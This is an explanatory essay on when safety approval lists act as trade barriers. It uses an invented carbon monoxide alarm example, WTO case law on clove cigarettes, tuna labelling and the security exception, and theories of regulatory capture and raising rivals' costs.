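# When safety approval lists become trade barriers, and how to tell the difference

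## What an approval list is and when it restricts trade

An approval list names the products or suppliers that an authority has cleared for sale, or for purchase by government bodies, and excludes all others. Governments keep approval lists for medicines, food additives, encryption products, telecom equipment and cloud services, and they have begun to keep them for AI systems. They usually do this because buyers cannot judge the danger themselves. For example, buyers cannot tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose, so a regulator checks for them.

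The same arrangement determines who may compete. A foreign supplier that is not on the list cannot sell in the market, just as under an import ban, whether its product is dangerous or merely untested.

### An invented case: the carbon monoxide alarm

Suppose several families in one country have died because cheap carbon monoxide alarms failed to sound. The government then forbids shops to sell any alarm not on the safety ministry's list. To get a model listed, the maker sends samples to the ministry's laboratory, where technicians expose them to the gas and check that each one sounds within 90 seconds. Officials then visit the factory to confirm that the alarms on the production line match the samples. The tests, visit and paperwork cost the maker $60,000, and a listing lasts three years.

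A domestic maker sells 200,000 alarms a year at $20 each, so over three years the $60,000 comes to ten cents an alarm. A foreign maker expects to sell 5,000 a year, so the same bill comes to $4 an alarm, a fifth of the price. Its alarm has already passed an equally demanding test at home, but the ministry accepts results only from its own laboratory. The foreign maker decides not to apply, so a working alarm stays off the market even though no official has refused it and the rule does not mention nationality.

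### Kinds of list

The ministry could instead have kept an exclusion list, naming the alarms it had found faulty and leaving shops free to sell the rest. Shops could then have sold alarms that nobody had examined, which an approval list forbids. When the ministry is slow, an approval list keeps safe new products off the market, while an exclusion list leaves dangerous ones on sale. An approval list therefore makes the supplier pay to prove that a product is safe and bear the losses from waiting for approval.

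Lists also differ in whether they cover products or suppliers. The ministry lists models of alarm, so every new model needs a new test. If it listed makers instead, one clearance would cover everything a firm sold, and a good alarm from an uncleared firm would be excluded. Listing suppliers also allows criteria that have little to do with the product, such as a firm's finances, record or owner. Governments call a firm a high-risk supplier when they restrict it because of who owns it or which state can command it, without having found a fault in what it sells. Many lists mix the two, as the ministry does when it tests the alarm and then inspects the factory.

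Finally, a list can control entry to the whole market or only to public procurement, meaning purchases by government bodies. Under a procurement list, schools and barracks would have to buy listed alarms, but households could buy any alarm. The foreign maker would lose fewer customers, unless the government was the main buyer. The choice also changes which trade rules apply. Appleton (2003), in *Technical Barriers to Trade*, gives the example of a government's specifications for its own trucks, which the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on product rules does not cover. A separate agreement on procurement might cover them, but it binds only the members that have joined it and covers only some of their purchases.

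### The steps that lists share

That procurement agreement, the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), sets detailed rules for running a list of suppliers, which it calls a "multi-use list". These rules give a fair picture of the steps in running any approval list, whether it covers firms or products.

1. **Criteria.** The authority decides what an applicant must satisfy. Under the agreement a public buyer has to publish its conditions and the methods by which it will check them. It may set only those conditions that are essential to show that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity for the work.
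2. **Evidence.** The applicant supplies test results or documents, or opens its factory to inspectors. A buyer under the agreement must take account of the supplier's business abroad as well as at home, and may not insist that the supplier has already won a contract from a particular government.
3. **Decision.** Officials compare the evidence with the criteria and list the applicant or refuse. Suppliers may apply at any time, and the buyer must add all who qualify "within a reasonably short time".
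4. **Renewal.** Most listings run out. The buyer has to announce how long the list is valid and how suppliers can renew it, or else how it will tell them that the list has ended.
5. **Removal.** The authority can strike off a product or firm. The agreement allows a buyer to exclude a supplier, where evidence supports it, on grounds such as bankruptcy, false declarations, serious crime or persistent failure on earlier contracts.
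6. **Appeal.** A refused or delisted supplier asks for a second look at the decision. To argue its case it needs to know the reasons, and the agreement obliges the buyer to give them in writing on request.

A supplier can also lose its approved status for reasons outside its control. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes suspension, which is temporary, from withdrawal, which cancels the approval. One of its examples is a suspension because the certifier has temporarily stopped doing that type of work.

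### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection and certification that shows that a product meets set requirements. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC classify it by who performs it. In first-party assessment, the maker tests its own product. In second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product assesses it, such as a retailer that checks alarms before stocking them. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. ISO and IEC count regulators who act for consumers, and any outside body they control, as second parties. The ministry's laboratory in the alarm case is therefore not a third-party assessor.

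Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* describes it as "checking the checkers". The Bank warns that a body that certifies products should not also decide who else may certify them. It sees a similar conflict where the organisation that sets standards earns its income by testing against them. In 94 percent of low-income countries, the national standards body takes part in conformity assessment. The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards in Ethiopia and 12,000 in Germany, so an Ethiopian exporter may have nobody nearby whose assessment a foreign ministry would accept.

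Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts another's tests, inspections or approvals, so that a firm doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. The ministry might accept a foreign laboratory's measurements but still apply its own 90-second limit to them. Or it might accept the foreign approval itself, and with it the foreign government's standard for what is safe enough.

### Three meanings of "protectionist"

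Critics may call a list protectionist for its intent, if officials adopted it to shield domestic firms, or for its effect, if it costs foreign firms more than domestic ones. The law professor Alan Sykes (1999), in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, applied the term "regulatory protectionism" to any cost disadvantage that a regulation imposes on foreign firms by discriminating against them or in a way that is "unnecessary to the attainment of some genuine, nonprotectionist regulatory objective". Such protectionism "need not be deliberate", and it can come from the testing procedure as easily as from the safety requirement.

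The alarm list is plainly protectionist by effect, since the foreign maker would pay $4 an alarm, compared with ten cents for a domestic one. Whether it was meant to be protectionist is unknown. Suppose the foreign maker's bill would fall from $60,000 to $15,000, or $1 an alarm, if the ministry accepted the foreign laboratory's results. That $1 is the price of the safety check, and the other $3 is excess cost, which is protectionist in Sykes's sense.

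An effect on trade is too broad a test on its own because almost every safety rule has one. Foreign firms must translate the regulations, hire lawyers and find out which office is in charge, and they often sell too little in a given country to spread these costs. Sykes gives the example of a country that sets strict exhaust limits for all cars to get cleaner air. Foreign carmakers with small sales there pay more per car, but he does not regard the limits as protectionist if no milder rule would bring the same air quality. Marceau and Trachtman (2014), in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, concede that it is sometimes difficult to distinguish a protectionist measure from one that restricts trade only incidentally.

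Such rules are widespread, which is another reason not to condemn them for their effect on trade. The World Bank's *International standards proliferate, reshaping global economy* (2025) puts the share of world trade under non-tariff measures, such as pesticide limits and labelling rules, at 90 percent, up from 15 percent in the late 1990s. The rise is probably less steep than it looks, because the World Bank's chart of the trend counts only measures enacted since 1996 and leaves out older rules still in force. The figure measures how much trade is subject to these rules, many of which exist for good reason.

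Intent has the opposite weakness, because outsiders can seldom prove it and much harm to trade happens without it. Sykes blames oversight, indifference and poor information as well as deliberate design. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025 Main Messages* (2025) describes regulators in different sectors who duplicate one another's requirements until these become "home-grown nontariff barriers". The ministry may distrust foreign laboratories simply because it has never visited one.

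Excess cost is the most useful meaning of "protectionist" for judging an approval list, because it separates the part of the burden that improves safety from the part that doesn't. From here on, "protectionist" has this meaning unless qualified.

Sykes also makes an economic argument for singling out the excess. A tariff and a needless rule can protect domestic firms equally well, but only the tariff raises revenue. Sykes's example of a needless rule is one that makes foreign sellers hire someone to sit on a flagpole and cluck like a chicken. Suppose the needless $3 of testing raises the price of every alarm by $3 and cuts imports from 300,000 to 200,000 a year. Some sales no longer happen, and some production moves to costlier domestic factories. With straight-line supply and demand, that loss is half of $3 times 100,000, or $150,000 a year. A $3 tariff would cause the same loss but would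 also raise $600,000 for the treasury. Under the testing rule, foreign makers spend that $600,000 on repeat tests, so the total loss is $750,000, five times as much.

He adds that if the laboratory earns more from the repeat tests than its staff and equipment could earn elsewhere, part of the money is a transfer to the laboratory, so the waste is smaller. If approval is so hard to get that no foreign firm tries, nobody spends anything on compliance, and the list works like an ordinary import ban.

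The excess-cost definition misses some cases. For example, the ministry might cut the time limit from 90 seconds to 60 because it knows that only the domestic maker's alarm is that fast. Sixty seconds really is safer, and no cheaper rule achieves the same safety, so the change would largely pass an excess-cost test even though the motive looks wrong. The motive also looks wrong when a government keeps a strict list for alarms, which are mostly imported, but none for gas heaters, which are mostly made at home and kill as many people. Sykes's definition can cover some such cases because the word "genuine" excludes a safety aim that is only a pretext. In practice, evidence of intent still matters, mainly for deciding whether to believe the stated aim.

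Looking at effects helps identify rules that are necessary for their aim but whose benefits hardly justify the trade they block. A limit of 60 seconds might save one life in a decade and end most of the import trade. Sykes would not call it protectionist. He expects governments to bargain over such rules instead of asking a tribunal to weigh lives against exports, and the legal tests mostly take the same approach. Statistical tests begin with effects because they are easier to observe than necessity.

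### How much restriction safety needs

A restriction is excessive if a less costly measure would achieve the same safety aim. Sykes imagines a regulator that requires a type of airbag made only at home, though other types protect passengers just as well. He imagines another that sends every product to a single laboratory, which quietly handles domestic goods faster, though other laboratories could do the testing. In both cases the country could drop the restriction without reducing safety.

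Sykes allows that a rule with few permitted options can be so much cheaper to check that the saving justifies it, and a ministry with one laboratory might make this argument. Unequal treatment can occasionally be justified too. He mentions an import ban on British cattle alone, at a time when "mad cow" disease may have been confined to Britain. So a single laboratory or a different rule for one country is a reason to look for alternatives, and whether the restriction is justified depends on whether those alternatives would work as well.

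### The two errors

A list can admit a product that is unsafe or exclude one that is safe. Suppose sellers submit 100 alarm models, 20 of them faulty. At the 90-second limit, the ministry's test catches 18 of the faulty models and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 good ones. At 60 seconds, it catches 19 and wrongly fails 16. The stricter limit keeps one more faulty model off the market but also excludes twelve more working ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people the faulty model would have killed. Testing more samples of each model would reduce both errors, but it would cost more, which would affect small foreign sellers first.

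The ministry's count of refusals leaves out firms that never applied, such as the foreign maker in the invented case. The cost of compliance and certification deters such firms, and the World Bank says it can reach $425,000 for a firm in a low- or middle-income country. Sykes points to lists of approved food additives, which can keep out imports whose ingredients other countries know to be safe. According to the World Bank, weak mandatory standards damage health and the environment, while very strict ones raise prices and drive out producers, as when only large dairies can afford to meet the safety rules.

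Any test makes mistakes, and excluding a safe product can hurt domestic newcomers too, so exclusion is not in itself protectionist. It becomes protectionist when the mistakes or the costs fall more heavily on foreign suppliers and the authority could have avoided them without admitting more unsafe goods.

Trade disputes mostly concern this error. Staiger and Sykes (2009), in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, note that earlier economic models predicted a race to the bottom, with countries loosening their rules to compete, whereas WTO rules and disputes centre on regulation that is too strict. An exporter shut out by a list has a government to complain on its behalf, while people who buy a faulty alarm that passed the ministry's test have to take the matter up with the ministry themselves.

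## How trade law separates safety rules from protection

A government that objects to another country's approval list can bring a case to the WTO, where a panel, normally of three trade specialists, hears both sides and writes a report. For goods, the panel mainly applies the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT agreement). Until December 2019, the losing side could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, a standing court. Its reports on clove cigarettes and canned tuna explain how panels should apply the agreement's main articles.

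The agreement has separate rules for the criteria in an approval list and for checking that products meet them. Article 2 governs "technical regulations", meaning mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. Articles 5 and 6 govern the checks, known as conformity assessment. In the carbon monoxide alarm case, the 90-second limit comes under Article 2, while the ministry's laboratory, its factory visit and the $60,000 bill come under Articles 5 and 6. A criterion about who owns the supplier fits neither set of rules well, because it describes a firm and not a product. A complainant would probably have to challenge it under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods, whose equal-treatment rule applies to any law affecting the sale of imports.

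### Whether imports fare worse, and why

Under Article 2.1, governments must treat imports no less favourably than "like" products made at home or in any other country. The WTO's Appellate Body explained how to apply this in US–Clove Cigarettes (2012), a complaint by Indonesia. The panel starts by identifying the like products, which are those that compete closely with the imports. It then applies a two-step test:

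1. **Detriment.** The panel decides whether the rule has changed the conditions of competition to the disadvantage of the imports as a group.
2. **Reason.** If the rule's wording is neutral, the panel decides whether that disadvantage stems exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction". It looks at how the rule is built and how it works in practice, and in particular at whether it is even-handed.

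A rule that fails the second step is de facto discrimination, meaning its wording is neutral but it treats foreign suppliers worse. Indonesia had argued that detriment alone was enough for a breach. The Appellate Body disagreed because Article 2.2 forbids only unnecessary obstacles to trade, and would have no purpose if Article 2.1 already forbade every obstacle.

The first step is harder for small exporters than it looks. In an earlier dispute, Honduras complained that a bond the Dominican Republic required from cigarette sellers cost more per cigarette for the importer of Honduran brands than for domestic producers. The Appellate Body held that this did not prove worse treatment, since the importer's cost per cigarette was higher only because it sold fewer. The foreign alarm maker would face the same objection, because its domestic rival pays the same $60,000. The foreign maker's government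 would do better to challenge the repeat test than the difference in cost per alarm.

### What decided the clove cigarettes case

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with any characterising flavour except tobacco or menthol. The aim was to reduce smoking among young people, because flavourings mask the harshness of tobacco and make it easier to start. Virtually all US imports of clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. Three domestic brands dominated the US cigarette market, and menthol cigarettes made up about 26 percent of it. At least 94 percent of cigarettes sold in the country in the decade before the ban were made there.

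The United States argued that clove and menthol cigarettes were not "like products" because people smoked menthols to satisfy an addiction and cloves to experiment or on special occasions. The Appellate Body replied that people could smoke either kind for either purpose. The United States also pointed out that the ban covered some domestic flavoured cigarettes, but these had been sold only briefly and had a small market share. In practice, the ban applied mainly to Indonesian products, while the exempt products were mainly American.

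The United States argued that it had exempted menthol cigarettes because banning them would put millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal, strain the health system and create a black market. The Appellate Body answered that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, which smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes. It was therefore unclear that these harms would occur. Menthol also masks harshness, just as cloves do, so the reason for banning clove cigarettes applied equally to menthol ones, and the United States lost the case.

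Indonesia had also alleged that the exemption was a political compromise with the US tobacco industry. The Appellate Body did not need to decide whether this was true, because the way the ban worked was sufficient evidence. This makes Article 2.1 useful against approval lists, since complainants can rarely prove what officials intended.

The United States could have kept its ban on clove cigarettes and ended the unequal treatment by banning menthol cigarettes as well, but Indonesia still could not have sold its clove cigarettes there. Article 2.1 does not cover uneven treatment of products that do not compete, so a country could have a strict approval list for alarms and none for gas heaters without breaching it.

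### Whether a milder rule would do as well

Under Article 2.2, technical regulations must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". The listed objectives include health, safety, the environment, the prevention of deceptive practices and national security, and others may qualify. This test is close to Sykes's idea of excess cost, except that a complainant has to prove the excess to a panel.

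The WTO's Appellate Body set out the method in US–Tuna II (2012). The panel decides for itself what the rule is for and need not accept the government's account. It then considers how much the rule contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences would be if the aim were not met. In most cases it also compares the rule with an alternative, which the complainant usually proposes. The alternative must restrict trade less, contribute as much to the aim, and be reasonably available. The defending government can win by showing that the alternative fails any one of these tests.

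The rule does not have to fully achieve its aim, and the government chooses how much protection it wants. This makes it hard to win a case under Article 2.2 against a strict rule that does some good. A complainant could not challenge a 60-second limit for alarms by proposing the 90-second limit as an alternative, because that would protect families slightly less.

### How the United States lost and then won over tuna

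US–Tuna II shows how a rule can comply with one of the two articles and breach the other. The case concerned the conditions for calling tuna "dolphin-safe" in the United States. Shops could sell tuna without the label, but shoppers valued the label. The Appellate Body held the government responsible for the effect on Mexican sales, although shoppers chose what to buy, because the government's rules determined which products could carry the label.

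In the eastern tropical Pacific, schools of tuna swim beneath certain dolphins. Mexico's fleet, which fishes almost exclusively there, chases the dolphins and encircles them with a net to catch the tuna below, a method known as setting on dolphins (WTO, 2018). Mexico and the United States had both joined an international agreement that allowed the method within limits on dolphin deaths. Observers counted 1,168 deaths in the area in 2008, when the limit was 5,000 a year. The agreement had its own dolphin-safe label for tuna from nets in which no dolphin had died or been seriously injured. The United States refused its own label to all tuna caught by setting on dolphins, however few had died.

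Mexico proposed that the United States accept the international label alongside its own. The panel agreed that this would protect dolphins equally well and restrict trade less, so it found a breach of Article 2.2. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2012 because Mexico's proposal would protect dolphins less. Outside the eastern tropical Pacific, the proposal would change nothing because the international agreement did not apply there. Inside it, tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins could carry the label. The panel itself had accepted evidence that the chase could harm dolphins that escaped the net, for example by separating calves from their mothers.

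The United States still lost under Article 2.1. Boats using most other methods outside the eastern tropical Pacific could get the label without certifying that they had killed no dolphins, even though some of those methods also killed dolphins. In 2009, 98.5 percent of US canned tuna imports by volume qualified for the label. The Appellate Body accepted that setting on dolphins was particularly harmful, but found that the rules were not "calibrated" to the risks of different fishing methods in different areas. The United States objected that putting observers on boats everywhere would be costly, but the Appellate Body replied that observers were not the only solution and that the US rules already provided for a captain's certificate in some circumstances.

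The United States changed its rules, but the WTO also ruled against the first revision. Coglianese and Sapir, in *Risk and Regulatory Calibration*, trace that defeat to the same lack of calibration. The United States then tightened its requirements for other fisheries in 2016, and in 2018 the WTO's Appellate Body found the revised rules consistent with Article 2.1. It approved a comparison based mainly on the harm to dolphins each time a boat set its net. Mexico had wanted the panel to consider total harm and the effect on dolphin populations as well.

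According to the US trade office's *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*, Mexico had been challenging US dolphin-safe labeling rules for tuna since 2008. Ten years later, tuna caught by its fleet's usual method still could not carry the label. Mexico was right that the rules were uneven, but the United States fixed this by tightening them for everyone else. Likewise, an exporter could prove that an approval list is uneven and remain shut out because the importing country made the list stricter for others.

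### Rules for testing

Exporters can also lose a market because of how an authority checks products. According to a WTO guide reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), firms struggle to get foreign approval because experts disagree about the best test, bureaucracies are slow, and protectionist groups sometimes manipulate the process. Articles 5 and 6 of the TBT agreement set duties for the authority, and the table applies them to the alarm ministry.

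| Duty | What the alarm ministry would have to do |
|---|---|
| Equal access (5.1.1) | Let foreign makers apply on terms no worse than those for domestic makers in a comparable situation |
| No excess strictness (5.1.2) | Check only as strictly as it needs to be adequately confident that an alarm meets the limit, given the danger if it does not |
| Speed (5.2.1, 5.2.2) | Keep foreign applications out of a slower queue, disclose the usual processing time and explain delays |
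| Information and secrecy (5.2.3, 5.2.4) | Request only what it needs, and guard foreign makers' information as carefully as domestic makers' |
| Fees (5.2.5) | Charge fair fees compared with those for domestic alarms, allowing for the cost of distance |
| Modified products (5.2.7) | After a design change, check only what it needs to be confident that the alarm still complies |
| Complaints (5.2.8) | Have a procedure to review complaints and correct its mistakes |
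| Foreign results (6.1) | Accept foreign test results whenever possible, if satisfied that they give equivalent assurance |

The fee rule allows the ministry to charge more if an inspector has to fly to a foreign factory. The rule on foreign results applies only if the ministry itself is satisfied with them. However, if accreditation confirms that a foreign laboratory follows international guidelines, the ministry must take that into account. Article 6 only encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign assessors take part in their procedures.

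Article 5.1.2 is probably the foreign alarm maker's best argument. If the results of the test in its own country would give the ministry adequate confidence, the repeat test is stricter than necessary. The ministry could reply that it cannot tell how good the foreign laboratory is, and the case would then depend on the laboratory's competence.

The words "in a comparable situation" in Article 5.1.1 also give countries room to treat suppliers differently, and Russia relied on them in a dispute over Ukrainian railway equipment. It argued that it was unsafe to send inspectors to the Ukrainian factories. A WTO panel largely sided with Russia in 2018, but the Appellate Body partly reversed the panel's report in 2020. Russia had also refused to accept certificates issued in Belarus, its customs-union partner, because the equipment came from outside the union. Yet Russia had issued certificates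 under the same regulation to makers in Germany and Japan. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the refusal was a general requirement and not a few separate decisions.

### Government purchases and services

The TBT agreement does not cover lists used as government purchasing specifications, which Article 1.4 leaves to the procurement agreement. The GATT's equal-treatment rule also exempts government purchases. A government that has not joined the procurement agreement could therefore tell its schools and barracks to buy only listed alarms from domestic factories, and a foreign maker would have almost no WTO rule to invoke. If private landlords chose to copy the list, the maker would lose those customers too. Even a government that has joined the procurement agreement may depart from its rules for purchases indispensable to national security.

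Services are also outside the TBT agreement, which covers only products. A list of approved cloud computing providers comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under GATS, a government owes foreign suppliers equal treatment only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments, subject to any limits it wrote there. GATS rules on licensing and technical standards are much less extensive than Articles 5 and 6 of the TBT agreement. An AI model that customers use over the internet would probably also count as a service, but a downloaded model is harder to classify.

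### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT, the treaty's security exception, allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in situations involving nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, or "war or other emergency in international relations". A government that bars suppliers from a rival state would most likely rely on the emergency provision. According to the casebook chapter *Security Exceptions* (2025), no panel had interpreted the article before Russia–Traffic in Transit in 2019.

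Ukraine brought that case over Russian limits on goods crossing Russia on their way to Central Asia. The panel report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), records that since January 2016 Ukraine had been unable to send goods for Kazakhstan by road or rail across its border with Russia. The Canadian Bar Association says some shipments had to detour north and enter Russia from Belarus, and some had to carry identification seals and registration cards. According to HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019), Russia argued that the national security exception was entirely "self-judging" and that the panel could therefore only note that Russia had invoked it.

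The panel rejected this argument and held that it could review the claim, as Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) reported. It treated the existence of a war or emergency as a question of fact that it could decide itself. A state may define its essential security interests in good faith and decide what is necessary to protect them, as long as its measures are not implausible as protection. The panel found that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was an emergency and that the limits on transit met these conditions. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* remarks that WTO panels rarely find no breach.

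Governments that think each state should decide for itself when the security exception in Article XXI applies, as Russia did and the United States does, rely on the words "it considers". They can also argue that a state knows the threats it faces and bears the consequences if a panel misjudges them. Article XXI also lets a state withhold information when it thinks disclosure would harm its security, so a panel may have to rule without the most important evidence.

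The opposing view is that a self-judging exception would invite protectionism, because a minister could call a tariff or a closed supplier list a security measure and no one could challenge it. Other governments would then do the same, and their trade commitments would be worth little. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, read the 2019 ruling as denying governments the sole say and giving later panels a way to review abuse. Canada took a middle position in the case, arguing that each state should define its own security interests but must do so in good faith.

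The panel's reading fits the text better than Russia's, because there would have been no reason to list three situations if a government's word were enough. But its test is a weak check on protection, because it doesn't compare the measure with a milder one. A government in armed conflict with the alarm maker's home country could ban every alarm made there, and a panel would not consider whether testing the alarms would be enough.

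A panel has more room to object when the states involved have only an ordinary rivalry. In December 2022, panels rejected the US claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs met the emergency condition.

The TBT agreement has no exception worded like Article XXI. Its preamble recognises the right to protect essential security interests, and Article 2.2 lists national security as a legitimate objective. A government that defends a technical regulation on security grounds under Article 2.2 therefore still faces the usual comparison with rules that restrict trade less. It is unsettled whether the government could use Article XXI to excuse a breach of the TBT agreement.

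### Blocked appeals and the limits of a ruling

The United States appealed against the steel and aluminium rulings, but the WTO's Appellate Body could not hear the appeals. The United States had blocked appointments to it for years, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to take new cases. A panel report takes effect when the WTO's members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body has finished, so the losing side can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. The report in Russia–Traffic in Transit became final because the members adopted it in April 2019 without an appeal.

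Some governments, including the EU and China, have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators instead. China's 2026 complaint about EU supplier rules could therefore still end in a final ruling. The United States has not joined that arrangement, so it can block a ruling against one of its own lists.

A panel can decide whether a list's criteria treat competing products even-handedly, whether its tests are stricter than necessary, and whether a particular alternative would protect people as well with less harm to trade. It does not decide what level of safety a country should choose.

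Firms cannot bring WTO cases themselves, so the foreign alarm maker would have to persuade its own government to bring one, and perhaps to pursue it for as long as Mexico pursued the tuna case. If the government won, the importing country would have to change its list. If that country refused, the maker's government could seek permission to raise tariffs in return. The maker would normally receive nothing for the sales it had already lost.

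## Why approval lists come to favour established suppliers

An approval list can begin as an honest response to deaths and still become harder for newcomers to join over time. One reason is that the same bill can be a heavier burden for a smaller seller, as it was in the alarm case. The other is how firms and officials behave once the list exists. Researchers disagree about whether officials favour established firms because industry influences them or because they know those firms better.

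### The fixed cost of approval

Suppose getting a new medical monitor approved costs $2 million. That is $2 a unit for a firm that sells a million over the life of the approval, and $100 a unit for one that sells 20,000. If the monitor sells for $200, approval costs the large firm 1 percent of the price and the small firm half.

If each monitor brings in $40 more than it costs to make and ship, a firm must sell 50,000 to recover the $2 million. A firm that expects to sell 20,000 would earn back $800,000 and lose $1.2 million, so it doesn't apply.

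Repeating the approval in other countries makes this much worse. Suppose ten countries each require their own $2 million approval, and the small firm could sell 20,000 monitors in each. It would earn $8 million before approval costs and pay $20 million for approvals. If all ten countries accepted a single approval, it would pay $2 million and keep $6 million. A firm that sells a million monitors in each country would earn $400 million before approval costs and spend a twentieth of that on the ten approvals. If the first approval already gives the other nine countries adequate confidence, the remaining $18 million is an unnecessary cost that keeps out only the smaller firm.

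As in the alarm case, the smaller seller is often foreign. Smaller cloud providers face the same disadvantage when they try to sell to the US government, and critics of the secret US framework for AI models say it helps large firms.

A patent runs from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the product under protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, describes a 2026 economic model of this loss, in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13 percent. A start-up with one product also has no other sales to live off while it waits, unlike a large firm.

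Evidence from the United States suggests that approval costs hold back small firms especially. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lowered its requirements for some types of medical device but not others. Innovation rose in the deregulated types, most of all among smaller firms and firms with less experience of regulation. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Whether the old requirements were justified also depends on how much safety they provided.

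### Why listed firms defend the list

A firm that has paid for approval has a reason to want its competitors to pay as well. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule obtain the regulation they live under and benefit from it. He thought an industry would seek rules rather than cash because new firms would enter and share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He wrote that US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much.

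Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight mostly over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. They were also looser where roads were better, so protecting roads was probably a real aim too.

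This idea became known as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His theory does not imply that the largest firms always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more political influence than their sales would suggest. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later took a milder view. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, as when large drug companies can afford FDA trials more easily than small ones.

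Firms also need allies, since voters have little sympathy for a company that wants less competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) named his theory after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors shut. In the alarm case, the bereaved families and the domestic maker might both ask for a stricter list, and the families would be sincere. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones.

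Firms may come to support a rule they once opposed after they comply with it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on a US workplace limit for cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had met it, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when such a strategy is profitable. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, raising rivals' costs requires no such loss and can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business. In their model of a market with one dominant firm and many small ones, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

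Suppose the alarm ministry requires a sensor that the leading maker already uses, and small makers must spend $3 more per alarm to fit it. For each dollar the price rises, buyers want 10,000 fewer alarms a year and small makers produce 20,000 more. If the leading maker keeps its output at 200,000 alarms a year, the price rises by $2. Buyers then want 20,000 fewer alarms, and the small makers produce 20,000 fewer because they lose $1 on each alarm compared with before. The leading maker collects an extra $400,000 a year at no added cost.

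An approval fee raises a firm's average cost but not the cost of making one more alarm, so some small firms leave the market and others never enter. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, extended the theory of raising rivals' costs to costs of this kind.

### What reviewers get blamed for

If the ministry approves an alarm that later fails, newspapers will ask who approved it, but when it rejects a working alarm, nobody can name the family that went without one because the remaining models cost too much. An official who mainly wanted to avoid blame would therefore choose the 60-second limit over the 90-second one, even though it excludes more working alarms.

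Yandle argued that regulators, like most people, try to limit their own effort and risk of error. Simple, uniform rules leave them fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce, even if they cost firms more. The ministry's refusal to consider foreign test results fits this pattern, since judging each foreign laboratory would give officials many more chances to make a mistake.

A regulator can also gain from being cautious. Carpenter notes that the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, helped it win wider powers in 1962.

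Pressure can also speed up approval if the people who need a product are organised. AIDS protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI, and the agency approved the drug quickly. But a foreign maker's future customers usually haven't heard of its product, so they rarely organise to demand it.

### Favouring familiar firms without capture

Carpenter asked whether large and long-established firms would still do better if the regulator were completely neutral. He built a mathematical model, using drugs as the main example, in which no firm has political influence or better products than its competitors. In the model, familiar firms and early entrants still get faster approval.

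In the model, each product harms people at an unknown rate μ, which the regulator learns about from trials. The harm observed by time *t* is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ is the amount of noise. The regulator combines these results with what it believed beforehand. If its initial uncertainty about μ, measured as a variance, is *v*, its uncertainty after time *t* is

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

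The regulator gains *A* from approving a drug, mainly because approval satisfies the people who want it. The drug causes harm for as long as it is on sale, and the regulator discounts future harm at a rate δ. If it knew the rate of harm, μ, exactly, it would approve whenever μ was below δA. While it is uncertain about μ, it requires a lower estimate than that, because it could learn more by waiting and cannot repair its reputation by recalling a drug that has already hurt people. This extra margin shrinks as the remaining uncertainty, S(t), falls.

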